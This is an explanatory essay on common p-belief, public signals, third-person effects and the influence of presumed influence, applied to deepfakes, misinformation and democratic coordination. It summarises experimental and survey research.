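People could hardly ever act together if they needed perfect common knowledge. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, developed a weaker standard called common p-belief. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *Common p-Belief*, explain that a fact meets this standard if each person thinks it is at least p likely, thinks it at least p likely that everyone else does too, and so on at every further level. Monderer and Samet also found a version of Aumann's shortcut. An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone is at least p sure that it has happened. A fact is common p-belief if a p-evident event has happened and everyone who knew of that event would be at least p sure of the fact.

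In the bribe example, let the event be a screening that convinces 80% of the town. Suppose that whenever this happens, each resident is at least 90% sure that it has. If those who accept the recording plan to protest after such a screening, each of them thinks there is at least a 90% chance of a full hall. That is enough for them to protest, whether they would lose 1 point or 4 if the protest failed.

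Suppose deepfakes become common and the 90% falls to 60%, although the recording still convinces just as many people. The protest can still go ahead if protesters lose 1 point when it fails, because 60% is above the required 50%. It cannot go ahead if they lose 4 points, because that requires 80%. Whether this loss of confidence in other people stops the protest therefore depends on how severely the official can punish those who turn up.

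The generals' exchange never produces even common p-belief that the enemy is unprepared, for any p of one half or more. One imperfect announcement to both generals can therefore help them coordinate more than many messages between them. Morris and Shin's 1996 survey reports the general result that people acting in their own interests can coordinate almost as well as they would with common knowledge if and only if they have common p-belief with p close to 1.

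Coordination is harder when there are many possible choices. Morris and Shin consider a group whose members all want to make the same choice and can pick any point on a continuous scale. Which points are better for everyone depends on circumstances. If the circumstances are common knowledge, the group can always pick the best point, but with common p-belief, however close p is to 1, it can sustain only a convention that stays the same whatever the circumstances. A small shortfall in common knowledge can therefore leave people following a custom that they all have good reason to think is outdated.

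### When people partly rely on a public signal

Joining a protest is a yes-or-no decision. For decisions of degree, such as how much money to move out of a bank, Morris and Shin's 2002 model measures how heavily people rely on information they share. Each person i chooses a number aᵢ and wants it to be close both to an unknown truth θ and to the numbers other people choose. The weight r, between 0 and 1, measures how much matching other people matters. Everyone sees a public signal y with precision α, and each person also sees a private signal xᵢ with precision β. Precision is one divided by the variance of the signal's error, so a more precise signal has smaller errors. Each person's best choice is

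aᵢ = (1 − r) × (her estimate of θ) + r × (her estimate of the average choice)

If α and β are equal, her estimate of θ gives the two signals half the weight each. Her estimate of other people's average estimate gives the public signal three-quarters, because she knows they have seen the public signal but not her private one. One level further up, the public signal gets seven-eighths. The more she cares about matching other people, the more these higher levels count, so in equilibrium the public signal's weight in her choice is

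α / (α + β(1 − r))

With α = β and r = 0.5, the weight is 2/3. Now suppose she trusts the public signal as much as before but thinks everyone else ignores it and relies on their private signals. Her best estimate of the average choice is then her estimate of θ, and the weight she gives the public signal in her own choice falls to 1/2.

First-order distrust can produce the same fall. If everyone came to think the public signal was only half as precise, and this was common knowledge, the formula would also give 1/2. In this example, the belief that others ignore a broadcast reduces its influence as much as doubling the variance of its errors would.

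The effect of higher-order distrust grows with the need to match other people. At r = 0.9, it would cut the weight from 10/11 (about 91%) to 1/2. At r = 0, the weight would be 1/2 with or without it. Someone who wants to know whether a politician took a bribe, but plans to do nothing about it, loses little by misjudging what her neighbours think.

### Do people reason this way?

The experiments closest to the theory tested the effect of a public announcement. In 2014, Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Sultan Haque and Steven Pinker offered participants a choice between working alone for a guaranteed profit and working with a partner for a larger profit, paid only if the partner made the same choice. More participants took the risk when a loudspeaker had broadcast the payoffs to both partners than when a messenger had informed both or when each had found out separately. The researchers concluded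 that people treat common knowledge as a distinct category that makes it safe to rely on others. The experiments support the idea that losing common knowledge makes people more cautious, but the participants had no reason to suspect the loudspeaker, so the experiments didn't test whether fear of fakes makes people lose common knowledge.

One objection to the theory is that nobody reasons through dozens of levels of belief, and experiments on Morris and Shin's model support it. *Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2015) describes an earlier experiment by the same researchers in which pairs of participants tried to choose numbers close to both an unknown value and each other's choice. Each participant saw one private signal and one that the partner could also see, both equally precise. When participants were paid only for accuracy,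 they weighted the signals equally. They gave the shared signal more weight as matching the partner became more important, but still less than the equilibrium formula predicts.

Their choices were closer to what Cornand and Heinemann call level-2 reasoning, in which a person takes into account that others see the public signal but forgets that others do this too. With α = β and r = 0.5, a level-2 reasoner gives the public signal a weight of 5/8, compared with 1/2 for someone who ignores what others will do and 2/3 in equilibrium. A level-2 reasoner thus keeps three-quarters of the extra weight that the signal gets in equilibrium from being public. If she believed that others ignored the signal, she would cut its weight to 1/2.

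The objection is stronger against the theory's most dramatic results. After one message and a reply, most people would probably turn up, even though Rubinstein's proof implies that they shouldn't. Kajii and Morris give another extreme example, in which two people each see a number and know that the other person's number is almost the same. If the numbers are always identical, both people have common knowledge of whatever the numbers reveal. If the numbers can differ by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, common 90%-belief in many facts about them disappears. But by Kajii and Morris's formula, this can take several dozen rounds of "she believes that he believes", so people who stop at the second round would never notice.

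A simpler version of the worry remains, because in the bribe example the protest already fails when residents are wrong about what their neighbours believe, or about what their neighbours think of each other. Ordinary people do consider these levels of belief, and a questionnaire can measure them.

### When it is better not to coordinate

Higher-order distrust can also prevent harm by stopping a crowd from gathering. Suppose a genuine video shows a queue outside a solvent bank, and every depositor knows that the bank will fail if half of them withdraw their money. If each expects the others to dismiss the video as AI-generated, nobody rushes to withdraw and the bank survives. The same distrust could stop a mob from forming after a public accusation.

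Higher-order distrust can also start a panic. Suppose 80% of depositors recognise that the video is fake, but each of them thinks most of the others believe it. Each then has a reason to withdraw before the others do, and the bank could fail even though only a fifth of its customers believed the video. Expecting others to doubt something true tends to discourage joint action, good or bad, while expecting others to believe a fake can trigger it.

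Morris and Shin's 2002 model contains a more general argument against public signals. In it, one person's gain from matching others is another's loss, so society benefits only when choices are close to the truth. The best weight for the public signal in the example is then 1/2, but people give it 2/3, and any error in it affects everyone at once. On these assumptions, residents who wrongly thought that others ignored the signal would choose better than residents who understood each other. Their average squared error would be 0.50 instead of about 0.56, on a scale where using the private signal alone gives an error of 1.

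Making the public signal more precise can even leave people worse off. This happens if r is above one half and

β / α > 1 / ((2r − 1)(1 − r))

The right-hand side is smallest at r = 0.75, where it equals 8, so more public information does harm only if private information is more than eight times as precise. Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that the model actually favours transparency, because conditions like this one are met only in very special circumstances. If the two kinds of information are equally precise, people are better off with the public signal than without it. In the example above, removing the public signal would raise the error from 0.56 to 1.

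Morris, Shin and Tong, in their reply, *Social Value of Public Information*, welcomed the comment for opening a debate about how large the effect is in practice. According to Cornand and Heinemann, the reply also showed that public information can do harm even when it is more precise than private information, if the errors in people's private signals are correlated. Neighbours who rely on the same few accounts may well share errors in this way, so Svensson's reassurance is weaker for them. Cornand and Heinemann found that, in the original model, more precise public information always helps people who reason at level 2 or below, but can again do harm at level 3.

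Coordination still has value in the town with the bribed official. Morris and Shin's result depends on treating agreement as a contest with no value to society, but a protest, an election or an evacuation succeeds only if enough people act together. Losing a shared signal does harm in these cases, though it may help in a falling market, where copying other people is part of the problem.

### From one town to a whole public

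Farrell and Schneier (2018) extend this reasoning to political systems in *Common-Knowledge Attacks on Democracy*. They argue that a stable autocracy needs its citizens to agree on who is in charge, but the regime is safer if they are unsure who else opposes it and how much support a rival could attract. Citizens of a stable democracy need to know which coalitions are possible and how much support each could win. Flooding public debate with the same confusing messages therefore protects an autocracy but weakens a democracy.

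Tunisia before the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began there in late 2010, comes closest to the middle case in the bribe example. The government made everyone support it in public, so citizens couldn't tell how many others hated it. According to Farrell and Schneier, the government didn't watch Facebook closely enough. People could say there how much they detested their rulers, and a first incident led quickly to mass demonstrations. The story fits the theory well but doesn't test it, since a revolution has many causes.

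*We're getting the social media crisis wrong* (Farrell, 2025) argues that disinformation is a real problem but not the main one. Social media changes people's minds about facts less often than it changes "our beliefs about what other people think". Nobody can see the public directly, so people rely on elections, opinion polls and now social media feeds to picture it. Farrell compares the feeds with pornography sites, which cater to the unusual tastes of the few customers who pay and so give everyone else, including teenagers, a distorted idea of what other people want. On this view, social media gives a similarly distorted picture of the public's politics, and people adjust their loyalties and public statements to fit it.

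Farrell especially blames the platforms' owners, such as Elon Musk, whose own posts get special prominence on X. The statistician Cosma Shalizi replied, in *The Distortion Is Inherent in the Signal* (2025), that the distortion would persist under different owners. Small minorities write most of the posts and have most of the followers, and people who write a great deal tend to have unusual obsessions. Even an old-fashioned mailing list would mislead its readers about what people in general care about. If Shalizi is right, this is another source of false beliefs about other people that predates generative AI and would remain without it.

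Farrell presents the argument as a loose and partly speculative theory about opinions in general. Someone can be badly wrong about how many people oppose immigration and still judge correctly how many would accept a genuine recording. Later that year, Farrell and the political scientist Hahrie Han turned to AI in *AI and Democratic Publics* (2025), where they complain that researchers who want to improve democracy with AI have a narrow idea of democracy, centred on deliberation. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, a summary of the essay, Farrell asks instead how AI already in use affects people's understanding of politics.

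### Faking the audience

Hyska's Corruptionville remains the most direct application of the theory to deepfakes, but it is a thought experiment, and it concerns recordings of events. Other recent work suggests that AI can also damage common knowledge by faking the reaction to an event. In *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and Ness (2025) studied how people in Taiwan and India used AI for propaganda or defended against it. Defenders in Taiwan saw deception as only one part of a larger effort to distort how widespread certain narratives appeared online. AI helped propagandists work across languages and avoid detection. Such a campaign can mislead people about what others believe without making any false claim about an event.

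*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) tested the idea in a simulation where language models played users with realistic profiles. Adding 80 agents who argued against one side raised the share of opposed users by 12.5% in a debate on abortion and by 33.2% in a debate on capitalism. The simulated users may be easier to sway than people are, so these figures are poor predictions of the effect on a real platform. The paper also cites earlier research in which people identified AI-written text only 50 to 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, so a reader has almost no way to tell from the writing whether an apparent consensus is genuine.

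In the town, that would matter even to residents who accept the bribe recording. If eighty accounts comment that it is obviously AI, a resident who believes the recording may take the comments for her neighbours' opinions and stay at home. If she suspects that the accounts are bots, she can ignore the comments, but she then has to be just as suspicious of eighty supportive ones. Comments used to give her a rough idea of who else was convinced. Once she knows that anyone can fake them, she can learn less from them, even if nobody has faked any.

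## Do people think others are easier to fool, and are they right?

Communication researchers have studied people's guesses about how messages affect others for more than forty years, mostly by asking people how strongly a message affects them and how strongly it affects others. People usually say others are affected more. In *Another Point of View* (2023), by Andsager, Banning, Chung and colleagues, Douglas McLeod ranks this among the most robust findings in the field. It is much less clear whether people who answer this way are wrong about others.

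### Asking the same question twice

Davison based *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* on several small experiments and some older examples, one of which Monck (2007) quotes in *The Third Person Effect*. In surveys in 1945, the Opinion Research Corporation asked Americans whether the Nazis' mass killing of Jews had changed their attitudes toward Jews in the United States. Nearly four in five said it had not, but in one of the surveys over half expected other people's attitudes to change, for better or worse.

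The two answers are closer than they look. If a fifth of Americans had changed their attitudes, a respondent who expected "other people" to change was right about that fifth, and was wrong only if she meant most of the country.

Researchers now usually ask people to rate themselves and others on a scale, then subtract one rating from the other. Altay and Acerbi (2023), in *People Believe Misinformation Is a Threat Because They Assume Others Are Gullible*, did this for misinformation in general. In February 2022 they surveyed 300 people in the UK and 302 in the US. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that they could identify false or misleading news, then did the same for their friends and family and for people in general.

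| Average agreement that they can identify false news | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Oneself | 5.14 | 5.13 |
| Friends and family | 4.18 | 4.17 |
| People in general | 3.47 | 3.27 |

Overall, 77% of participants thought people in general were more vulnerable than themselves. The gap between their ratings of themselves and of people in general was 1.67 points in the UK and 1.86 in the US.

Altay and Acerbi tested five possible explanations for why people see misinformation as dangerous, including dislike of new technology and a belief that the world is dangerous. The strongest and most reliable predictor was the gap between how easily people think others are fooled and how easily they think they are fooled themselves, with correlations of 0.28 in the UK and 0.30 in the US. Most of that link came from believing that people in general are easy to fool, while beliefs about friends and family had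 no significant link to worry. All five factors together explained only about 10% of the differences in worry.

A survey taken at a single point in time also can't show whether a low opinion of the public makes people worry or whether alarming news coverage causes both. In a second pair of surveys, of 300 people in the UK and 299 in the US, people who worried more were also more willing to share alarming headlines about misinformation.

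### Does the gap extend to AI-generated content?

Saifuddin Ahmed (2023) found the same pattern for deepfakes in three questionnaire studies in the United States and Singapore. In all three, participants thought that deepfakes influenced other people more than themselves and that they were better than others at spotting them. Participants in the third study also took a detection test, and the gap between how they rated themselves and others did not predict their scores. In the second and third studies, this gap was larger among people with high cognitive ability, who may have assumed that being clever in general would help them with deepfakes.

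Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Third-Person Effects on the Perceptions of Deepfake Harms Among Seniors*, surveyed 153 people aged 55 and over about five kinds of harm from deepfakes: physical, financial, emotional, societal and relational. Participants thought others were much more likely than they were to encounter all five. The sample is small, and the question differs from Ahmed's, because a deepfake can harm someone who isn't fooled by it, such as a man whose colleagues believe a fake video of him.

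Fu and Li (2026) seem to disagree. In *We Are Equally Vulnerable?*, they concluded from 726 questionnaires that people recognise that AI-generated misinformation easily influences them too. But people can admit to being easy to fool and still think that others are easier to fool. *Between Concern and Epistemic Vigilance* (2026), a study of attitudes to AI-generated misinformation in three countries, reports this combination.

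As fakes improve, people may also become more willing to admit that they could be fooled. Chen and Chiu (2026), in *Cognitive Load, Emotional Asymmetry, and the Third-Person Effect*, ran a two-stage experiment in Taiwan. In the first stage, 497 people read a false health message in the style of the messaging app LINE. GPT-4 had written some of the messages, and others were adapted from real rumours. Participants correctly told machine-written messages from human ones 53.2% of the time, close to chance. Those who found the messages more mentally taxing to judge expected a smaller gap between the messages' influence on the public and on themselves. The gap was larger among those who rated themselves highly on AI literacy, critical thinking or checking information.

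Those links are correlations, because Chen and Chiu randomly assigned the messages but couldn't assign people's confidence or how hard they found the task. The second stage, with 378 people, tested a cause directly by giving some participants a short lesson on how AI works, on fact-checking or on emotional manipulation, while others read about travel. All three lessons narrowed the gap, by 0.38 to 0.52 points on a seven-point scale.

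A smaller gap between how easily people think they and others are fooled is not necessarily good for the town. A resident who learns to doubt her own judgement may still expect the loan clip to fool her neighbours, and she is also less sure whether the bribe recording is real.

### What an average gap can prove

Not everyone can be harder to fool than average, so researchers can sometimes detect an error without knowing how influential a message really was. Suppose everyone in a large group judges correctly both how strongly a video affected her and how strongly it affected the group on average. People it affected less than average will report a positive gap, people it affected more will report a negative one, and the gaps will cancel out. If people make mistakes, then

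average gap = (average error about others) − (average error about oneself)

A positive average gap therefore proves that the group has misjudged the effect on others, on themselves, or both, but not which. Suppose participants on average rate a video's effect on others at 4 and on themselves at 2, a gap of 2. If the true average effect is 2, they are right about themselves and overrate the effect on others. If it is 4, they are right about others and underrate the effect on themselves. If it is 3, they are wrong by one point about each.

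If the town's residents overrate the loan clip's effect on their neighbours, some of them stay home by mistake, but if they only underrate its effect on themselves, they are right that their neighbours fell for it.

The proof also requires "others" to mean the people surveyed. Altay and Acerbi recruited through a paid survey site, where the median participant had a bachelor's degree, but asked about people in general. Their participants may have been harder to fool than the public, and Altay and Acerbi warn against reading the gap as proof of bias. Even in a representative sample, 77% could be right. For example, if one person in ten believes ten false stories and the other nine believe one each, the average is 1.9 stories, and those nine are below it.

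Lyons (2022), in *Why we should rethink the third-person effect*, tested how far this confidence was justified. In three nationally representative surveys of 10,004 Americans in total, he compared how susceptible to false news people thought they were with their measured susceptibility. Of those who thought others were more susceptible than they were, 62% to 68% were indeed less susceptible than average. If their self-assessments had been unrelated to their actual susceptibility, the figure would be around half, or somewhat higher if a few very gullible people raised the average. Their confidence therefore had some basis, but about a third of them were wrong.

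People who are better than average can still overestimate how much better they are. In two large, nationally representative US surveys, three in four respondents overestimated their ability, relative to others, to tell legitimate headlines from false ones. On average, respondents placed themselves 22 percentiles too high.

Ahmed's detection test gives even less support to people's confidence, since the gap they saw between themselves and others had no connection with ability. Skill may matter less for spotting deepfakes than for spotting false headlines. Someone who follows politics closely can reject many false headlines because she knows the subject, but that knowledge doesn't help her recognize a synthetic face without visible flaws. If almost nobody can spot a good fake, as the Utah experiment suggested, few people have good reason to think they are much better at it than others.

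### Do we overrate others' gullibility or underrate our own?

Davison raised the possibility that people underestimate effects on themselves rather than overestimate effects on others. To find out which is true, researchers have to measure how much a message changed people's minds.

Douglas and Sutton (2004), in *Right about others, wrong about ourselves?*, did this in three small experiments in New Zealand. In the first, psychology students rated their agreement with six statements about gun control and guessed how their classmates would answer. A week later, 65 of them read a text against gun control. They then rated their current views, the views they remembered having before reading it, and their classmates' views at both times. Each student's actual change was the difference between her current answers and those from a week earlier.

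The second experiment, with 87 students, replaced the earlier session with a control group that read nothing. The other students read a text arguing that fossil fuels are harmless. The table shows average changes on seven-point scales.

| | Gun control | Fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|
| Actual change | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Change students saw in themselves | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Change students saw in classmates | 0.33 | 0.54 |

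Students estimated fairly accurately how much the texts had changed their classmates' views, but hardly noticed the change in their own. In the gun control experiment, they remembered their old views as closer to their new ones than they really were. In a third experiment, which used a text against fossil fuels, Douglas and Sutton again found no sign that people overestimated the change in others. *The hidden impact of conspiracy theories* reports the same result for theories about the death of Princess Diana.

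These experiments are too small to rule out moderate errors in how people judge others, and all of them used written arguments rather than fake recordings. Other researchers have reached different answers. According to Douglas and Sutton, two experiments from the early 1990s found that people judged themselves more accurately than others, while one from 1988 found the opposite. Douglas and Sutton blame the scales, since a person who says a text moved her "+2" may not have moved two points on a separate attitude question. In *Another Point of View*, Patrick Meirick describes a 2018 experiment on opinion polls whose participants misjudged both themselves and others.

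Interventions that narrow the gap may not change what people think of others. In an experiment with 431 people, taking another person's perspective narrowed the gap for an undesirable message, but only because participants admitted to being more influenced themselves. They still thought the message affected others as much as before. The lessons in Taiwan could have worked the same way, in which case they would not help a resident who fears an empty hall.

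People can also be right about how much others' opinions changed but wrong about what those opinions are. Douglas and Sutton's students rated their classmates as more in favour of guns than themselves, with averages of 3.66 for classmates and 2.94 for themselves. The students and the classmates were the same people, so the two averages should have matched. Either the students misjudged each other, or they gave answers about themselves that sounded more respectable than their real views. If they misjudged each other, they estimated a text's effect on the class well but the class's opinion badly. A resident deciding whether to protest needs to know how many neighbours accept the recording, regardless of how much any one clip changed their minds.

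The survey experiments in *Misinformation Distorts Perceived Social Consensus, and Interventions Help Correct It* come closest to testing this question, because they compare participants' guesses about others' beliefs with what others believe. Participants overestimated how many people believed false statements. Seeing a false claim also raised their estimate of how many others believed it, by as much as it raised their own belief. A study that measured only the gap between people's own belief and their estimate of others' belief would miss this effect, because both rise together.

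The evidence that people overrate each other's credulity comes from written statements. No comparable study appears to exist for AI-generated images, audio or video, or for genuine recordings that people suspect of being fake. It is reasonable to expect a similar pattern for deepfakes, but a convincing video could fool so many people that high guesses of the number fooled would be correct.

### Who are the "others"?

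How easily people think others are fooled depends on whom they have in mind. Altay and Acerbi's participants thought their friends and family were much harder to fool than people in general. Meirick (2005), in *Rethinking the Target Corollary*, found that people also thought cigarette advertisements affected the public more than they affected their friends. Neighbours in a small town probably fall in between, so surveys about "people in general" may exaggerate how little residents trust each other's judgement. They may be a better guide to national politics, where nearly everyone else is a stranger.

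People also tend to think that those most at risk of being fooled are unlike themselves. In 119 interviews about fake news in Russia in spring 2024, younger people typically said that older people were most at risk. Older people said the young were, because they lacked maturity. The two groups can't both be right if they mean the same kind of risk.

McLeod, Detenber and Eveland, in *Behind the third-person effect*, found that people use a simpler theory to judge how a message affects others than how it affects themselves. They assume that more exposure means more effect on others, but that the effect on themselves also depends on other conditions. A resident who reasons this way will take the loan clip's wide circulation as evidence that it worked. She may forget that her neighbours, like her, have reasons to distrust the official's friends.

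Seeing how other people react can correct her view of how they were affected. Myojung Chung's essay in *Another Point of View* reviews experiments in which readers thought a news article had less influence on the public when commenters disagreed with it. Sceptical comments under the loan clip might therefore reassure a resident that it had failed, if she believed real people had written them.

Embarrassment also affects the answers, because people find it easier to say that a lie fooled others than to admit that it fooled them. For messages that people think they should listen to, such as public health advice, the gap often reverses, and they claim to be more influenced than others. Part of the gap may therefore exist only in what people tell researchers. Embarrassment mainly distorts what people say about themselves, so their estimates of others, which are what matter for higher-order distrust,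 may be more honest.

### Do people expect others to doubt the truth?

Third-person studies almost always measure how easily people think others would believe something false, and hardly ever whether they think others would reject something true. Chen and Chiu used only false health messages. Altay and Acerbi asked about the ability to identify false news, but someone who dismissed every story would also identify all the false ones. These studies support the idea that people expect their neighbours to believe the loan clip, but they give almost no information about whether people expect their neighbours to dismiss the bribe recording.

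Altay and Acerbi cite research showing that people are better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. If the same holds for video, residents may worry too much about neighbours who believe fakes and too little about neighbours who reject genuine recordings. They would then overestimate how many people accept the bribe recording, which would help to fill the hall.

The third-person pattern doesn't settle whether people expect others to believe a genuine recording, because the answer could depend on how a researcher words the question. Many people are proud of being hard to convince. If asked who is more sceptical of videos, they would probably name themselves, and so expect others to accept the genuine recording along with the fakes. But if asked who would wrongly dismiss a genuine recording, they might well name others, because in that case being sceptical looks foolish.

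Researchers could test this by adding one question to an experiment like the 2020 sorting task, in which Americans judged whether news videos were real. After each clip, participants would guess what share of the others had called it real. Half of the Republicans in that task called the genuine Obama clip real. If they had guessed that only 30% of their fellow Republicans did, they would have overestimated each other's doubt by 20 points, and if they had guessed 70%, they would have overestimated each other's trust by the same amount.

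## What do people do when they think others have been misled?

A wrong guess about the neighbours does harm only if it changes what someone thinks or does. A resident who believes the loan clip has fooled the town may carry on as before, or she may stay away from the council meeting, lose faith in the town's elections, or call for stricter rules on what people can post. Communication researchers call such reactions "the influence of presumed influence", after a 2003 article by Gunther and Storey.

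### A chain with two links

In this theory, a person sees a message or hears that one is spreading, estimates how strongly it affects other people, and changes her own attitude or behavior because of that estimate. The message doesn't have to persuade her, and she doesn't have to see it, since a news report about a fake can prompt the same estimate.

Suppose an alarming article raises a reader's estimate of how badly others have been misled by a points, and each extra point lowers her satisfaction with democracy by b points. The article may also lower her satisfaction by c points for other reasons, such as putting her in a gloomy mood. Then

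total fall in satisfaction = a × b + c

Only a × b is due to presumed influence. An experiment that compares readers of the article with non-readers measures the total effect, and separating the two parts takes further evidence. A one-time survey can't measure either part, because the causation may run the other way. People who have already lost faith in democracy may conclude that voters are easy to fool.

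### Losing faith in elections

Nisbet, Mortenson and Li (2021), in *The presumed influence of election misinformation on others*, explain why believing that other voters were misled might damage someone's faith in democracy. People accept decisions they dislike if they think the procedure was fair. A voter who thinks lies swayed the other side may accept that officials counted every vote correctly and still regard the result as tainted.

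In a March 2020 survey, 2,474 Americans rated how far they agreed with five statements about the influence of false or misleading news on themselves, and with the same five about other voters. The more they thought it influenced others, the less satisfied they were with American electoral democracy. After adjustment for presumed influence on themselves and other factors, people one standard deviation above average in presumed influence on others were about 0.22 standard deviations below average in satisfaction. The link was similar for Democrats, Republicans and independents, and it accounted for 4.7% of the differences in satisfaction.

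Among Democrats and independents, those who followed political news more closely also thought misinformation influenced other voters more. Nisbet and colleagues suspect that news about misinformation is responsible, since the number of American television stories mentioning it rose from 1,875 in 2015 to 6,071 in 2019. But people who followed the news were more satisfied with democracy on the whole.

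Northwestern University's *New research shows perceptions of online misinformation may undermine satisfaction with democracy* describes a follow-up study in which about 670 Americans answered all eight rounds of a survey between September 2020 and January 2021. The researchers asked how widespread misinformation had been in the election and, separately, how strongly it influenced other people. Only the second question measures a higher-order belief.

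The analysis compared each participant's answers across rounds, which removes the effect of stable characteristics such as a pessimistic temperament. Participants were less satisfied with democracy when they thought misinformation was more widespread than they usually did. The same was true when they thought it was more persuasive to others. The link with persuasiveness was strongest among liberals, weaker among moderates, and not statistically significant among conservatives.

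This is better evidence than a single survey, but comparing each person's answers over time doesn't rule out the effect of events during those months, which could have changed both answers. Many liberals watched Donald Trump's supporters claim that the election had been stolen. That gave them good reason to think that falsehoods had persuaded other people, and a separate reason to be unhappy with the state of democracy.

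### Telling people not to worry

The same researchers then ran an experiment with 2,177 Americans just before the 2022 midterm elections. One group answered the questions without seeing an infographic. The other four each saw an infographic that described online election misinformation as either widespread or rare, and as either able or unable to influence voters. The table shows how much each of these four groups differed from the first in satisfaction with democracy. The standard deviation of the answers was 1.8.

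| Description of misinformation | Difference in satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Widespread and persuasive | −0.26 |
| Widespread but not persuasive | −0.26 |
| Rare but persuasive | −0.15 (not statistically significant) |
| Rare and not persuasive | −0.38 |

If people become less satisfied because they think others have been misled, the persuasive versions should have lowered satisfaction more than the unpersuasive ones, and the reassuring version in the last row should not have lowered it at all. The researchers had predicted that the reassuring version would raise satisfaction, but it produced the largest fall. The four infographic groups did not differ significantly from one another, so the result doesn't prove that reassurance is worse than alarm. It suggests that an infographic on this subject lowers satisfaction whatever its content, and therefore that c accounts for most of the effect.

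In a further analysis of participants' beliefs after they saw the infographics, those who thought misinformation was widespread were less satisfied, but there was no significant link between satisfaction and how persuasive they thought misinformation was to others. Only the second belief is higher-order, so this weakens the case that higher-order distrust explains the panel result.

The experiment was a poor test of the higher-order belief, however, because the infographics hardly changed it. They accounted for 1.2% of the differences in how persuasive participants thought misinformation was to others. The two infographics that described misinformation as unpersuasive did not significantly lower that estimate compared with the group that saw none. If the infographics' effect on the belief was close to zero, any effect they had through the belief would be close to zero too, however strongly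 the belief influences the outcome. The experiment therefore neither confirmed nor refuted the theory.

The researchers offer three possible reasons for the last row. People who learn that lies are not to blame for the country's troubles may conclude that something deeper is wrong. They may not have believed the reassurance, since they rated that infographic as less credible than the others. Or years of worrying news may have taught them to feel bad about democracy whenever anyone mentions misinformation. The study's design may also have contributed, because only people who saw an infographic had to pass a comprehension test, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than what they saw.

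### An alarming article and a balanced one

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024), in *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, used a more realistic kind of message. In May 2022 they divided 1,790 Americans into three groups. One read an alarming article about online disinformation, written like ordinary journalism. Another read an article that cited the same research but added studies showing that false stories reach few people and have limited effects. The third read nothing. The table shows how the first two groups differed from the third on seven-point scales.

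| Answer | Alarming article | Balanced article |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up news is a problem for the country | +0.17 | −0.81 |
| Satisfaction with American democracy | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Support for restricting online speech | +0.19 | +0.02 |
| Importance of accepting election results | −0.10 (not significant) | +0.08 (not significant) |

The alarming article had small effects, and the fall in satisfaction only just reached statistical significance. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expect such effects to add up, because people read many warnings over the years. Concern was already at 5.6 out of 7 in the group that read nothing, so one more warning could raise it only a little.

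The balanced article, which lowered concern by 0.81 points, is a sharper test of whether concern reduces satisfaction. If the alarming article's 0.17-point rise in concern had caused the whole 0.19-point fall in satisfaction, the balanced article should have raised satisfaction by about 0.9 points, but satisfaction did not rise. The alarming article may have lowered satisfaction by some other route, chance may have inflated the result, or satisfaction may fall more easily than it recovers.

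Among people who read nothing, each extra point of concern went with roughly 0.2 points less satisfaction and 0.5 points more support for restrictions. If concern had caused all of this, the balanced article should have raised satisfaction by about 0.17 points and cut support for restrictions by about 0.38. The experiment can't rule out that rise in satisfaction, which lies just within its margin of error, but it does rule out a fall in support that large. Although people who worry more about misinformation tend to favour restrictions more, the worry doesn't seem to cause most of that support.

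The last row matters most for elections. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected people who read about gullible voters to become less willing to accept defeat. They asked participants whether it is important to accept an election result even if the winning side repeatedly used arguments that had been proven false. Neither article detectably changed their answers. The experiment could have missed a small shift, but it provides no evidence that a single warning makes people reject results.

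The question about concern also did not mention other people. A participant who calls made-up news a big problem may be worried about her neighbours, herself or the reputation of journalism. The study therefore shows the effects of concern about misinformation, and only part of that concern is higher-order distrust.

### What opponents expect of each other

A study of party supporters changed beliefs about other people much more successfully. *False assumptions about election malfeasance could create a 'death spiral' for democracy* (Dizikes, 2023) describes how Alia Braley and four colleagues asked 1,973 Americans about seven undemocratic actions, such as banning the other side's rallies. On average, Democrats estimated that Republicans would support 5.0 of the seven, but Republicans said they would support 1.2. Republicans estimated that Democrats would support 5.2, but Democrats said 1.5.

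Some participants probably understated their own willingness to break the rules out of embarrassment, but these gaps are so large that this is unlikely to explain them fully. People who expected the worst of their opponents were also more willing to break the rules themselves.

In an experiment with 2,545 people, the researchers told some participants how their guesses compared with what the other party's supporters had said. On a scale from 0 to 1, these participants rated their opponents' willingness to undermine democracy at 0.40, compared with 0.64 among those who received no feedback. The participants who received feedback were also less willing to break democratic norms themselves and less likely to vote, in hypothetical elections, for candidates who would.

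This is the clearest evidence in this literature that a belief about others can change what people are prepared to do. The feedback changed the belief substantially, and people's conduct, or at least their stated intentions, changed with it. But the belief was about what opponents wanted, not whether they had been fooled. A Democrat who learns that Republicans support fair elections may still think that Republicans believe every fake they see. The study shows that the second link, from belief to action, can be strong when the belief is about a threat. A belief that others are mistaken may be less frightening and have less effect.

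### How reports about misled people can mislead

The reactions so far have been emotional or political, but Harris describes an effect on reasoning, in which exaggerated reports of how many people believe a false story lead more people to believe it. These reports act as higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about the quality of evidence. They make whatever convinced the believers look better than it is, even to someone who hasn't seen it.

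People who only pretend to believe a story out of party loyalty may not recognise the same pretence in others. Harris argues that they often pretend because they think the rest of the group is sincere. To see through the pretence, they would have to notice a large collective performance whose extent even scholars dispute. Supporters can also learn something new from the report, even though they already know what their side says. Some of them make the claim because the candidate did, or because they dislike pollsters, so a high figure can still surprise them.

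The same reports can also make people too sure of themselves. Harris imagines a town arguing about whether to close schools and businesses during an epidemic. Some opponents of the closures worry about children's education and lost income, while others claim that a secret elite is behind the plan. The conspiracy theory gets more press coverage, so supporters of the closures come to think that most of the opposition rests on it and see no reason to reconsider their position.

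Given what they have read, supporters can be rational to discount the opinions of opponents who seem to have been fooled, because such opinions are poor evidence of what is true. But if the opponents are right, the supporters lose a chance to find out.

The argument holds only if such reports exaggerate. If fakes do fool most of a town, a report of this is accurate evidence that residents should take into account. The argument also implies a harm that satisfaction surveys can't detect, because a person may feel content with democracy while wrongly dismissing half of its voters.

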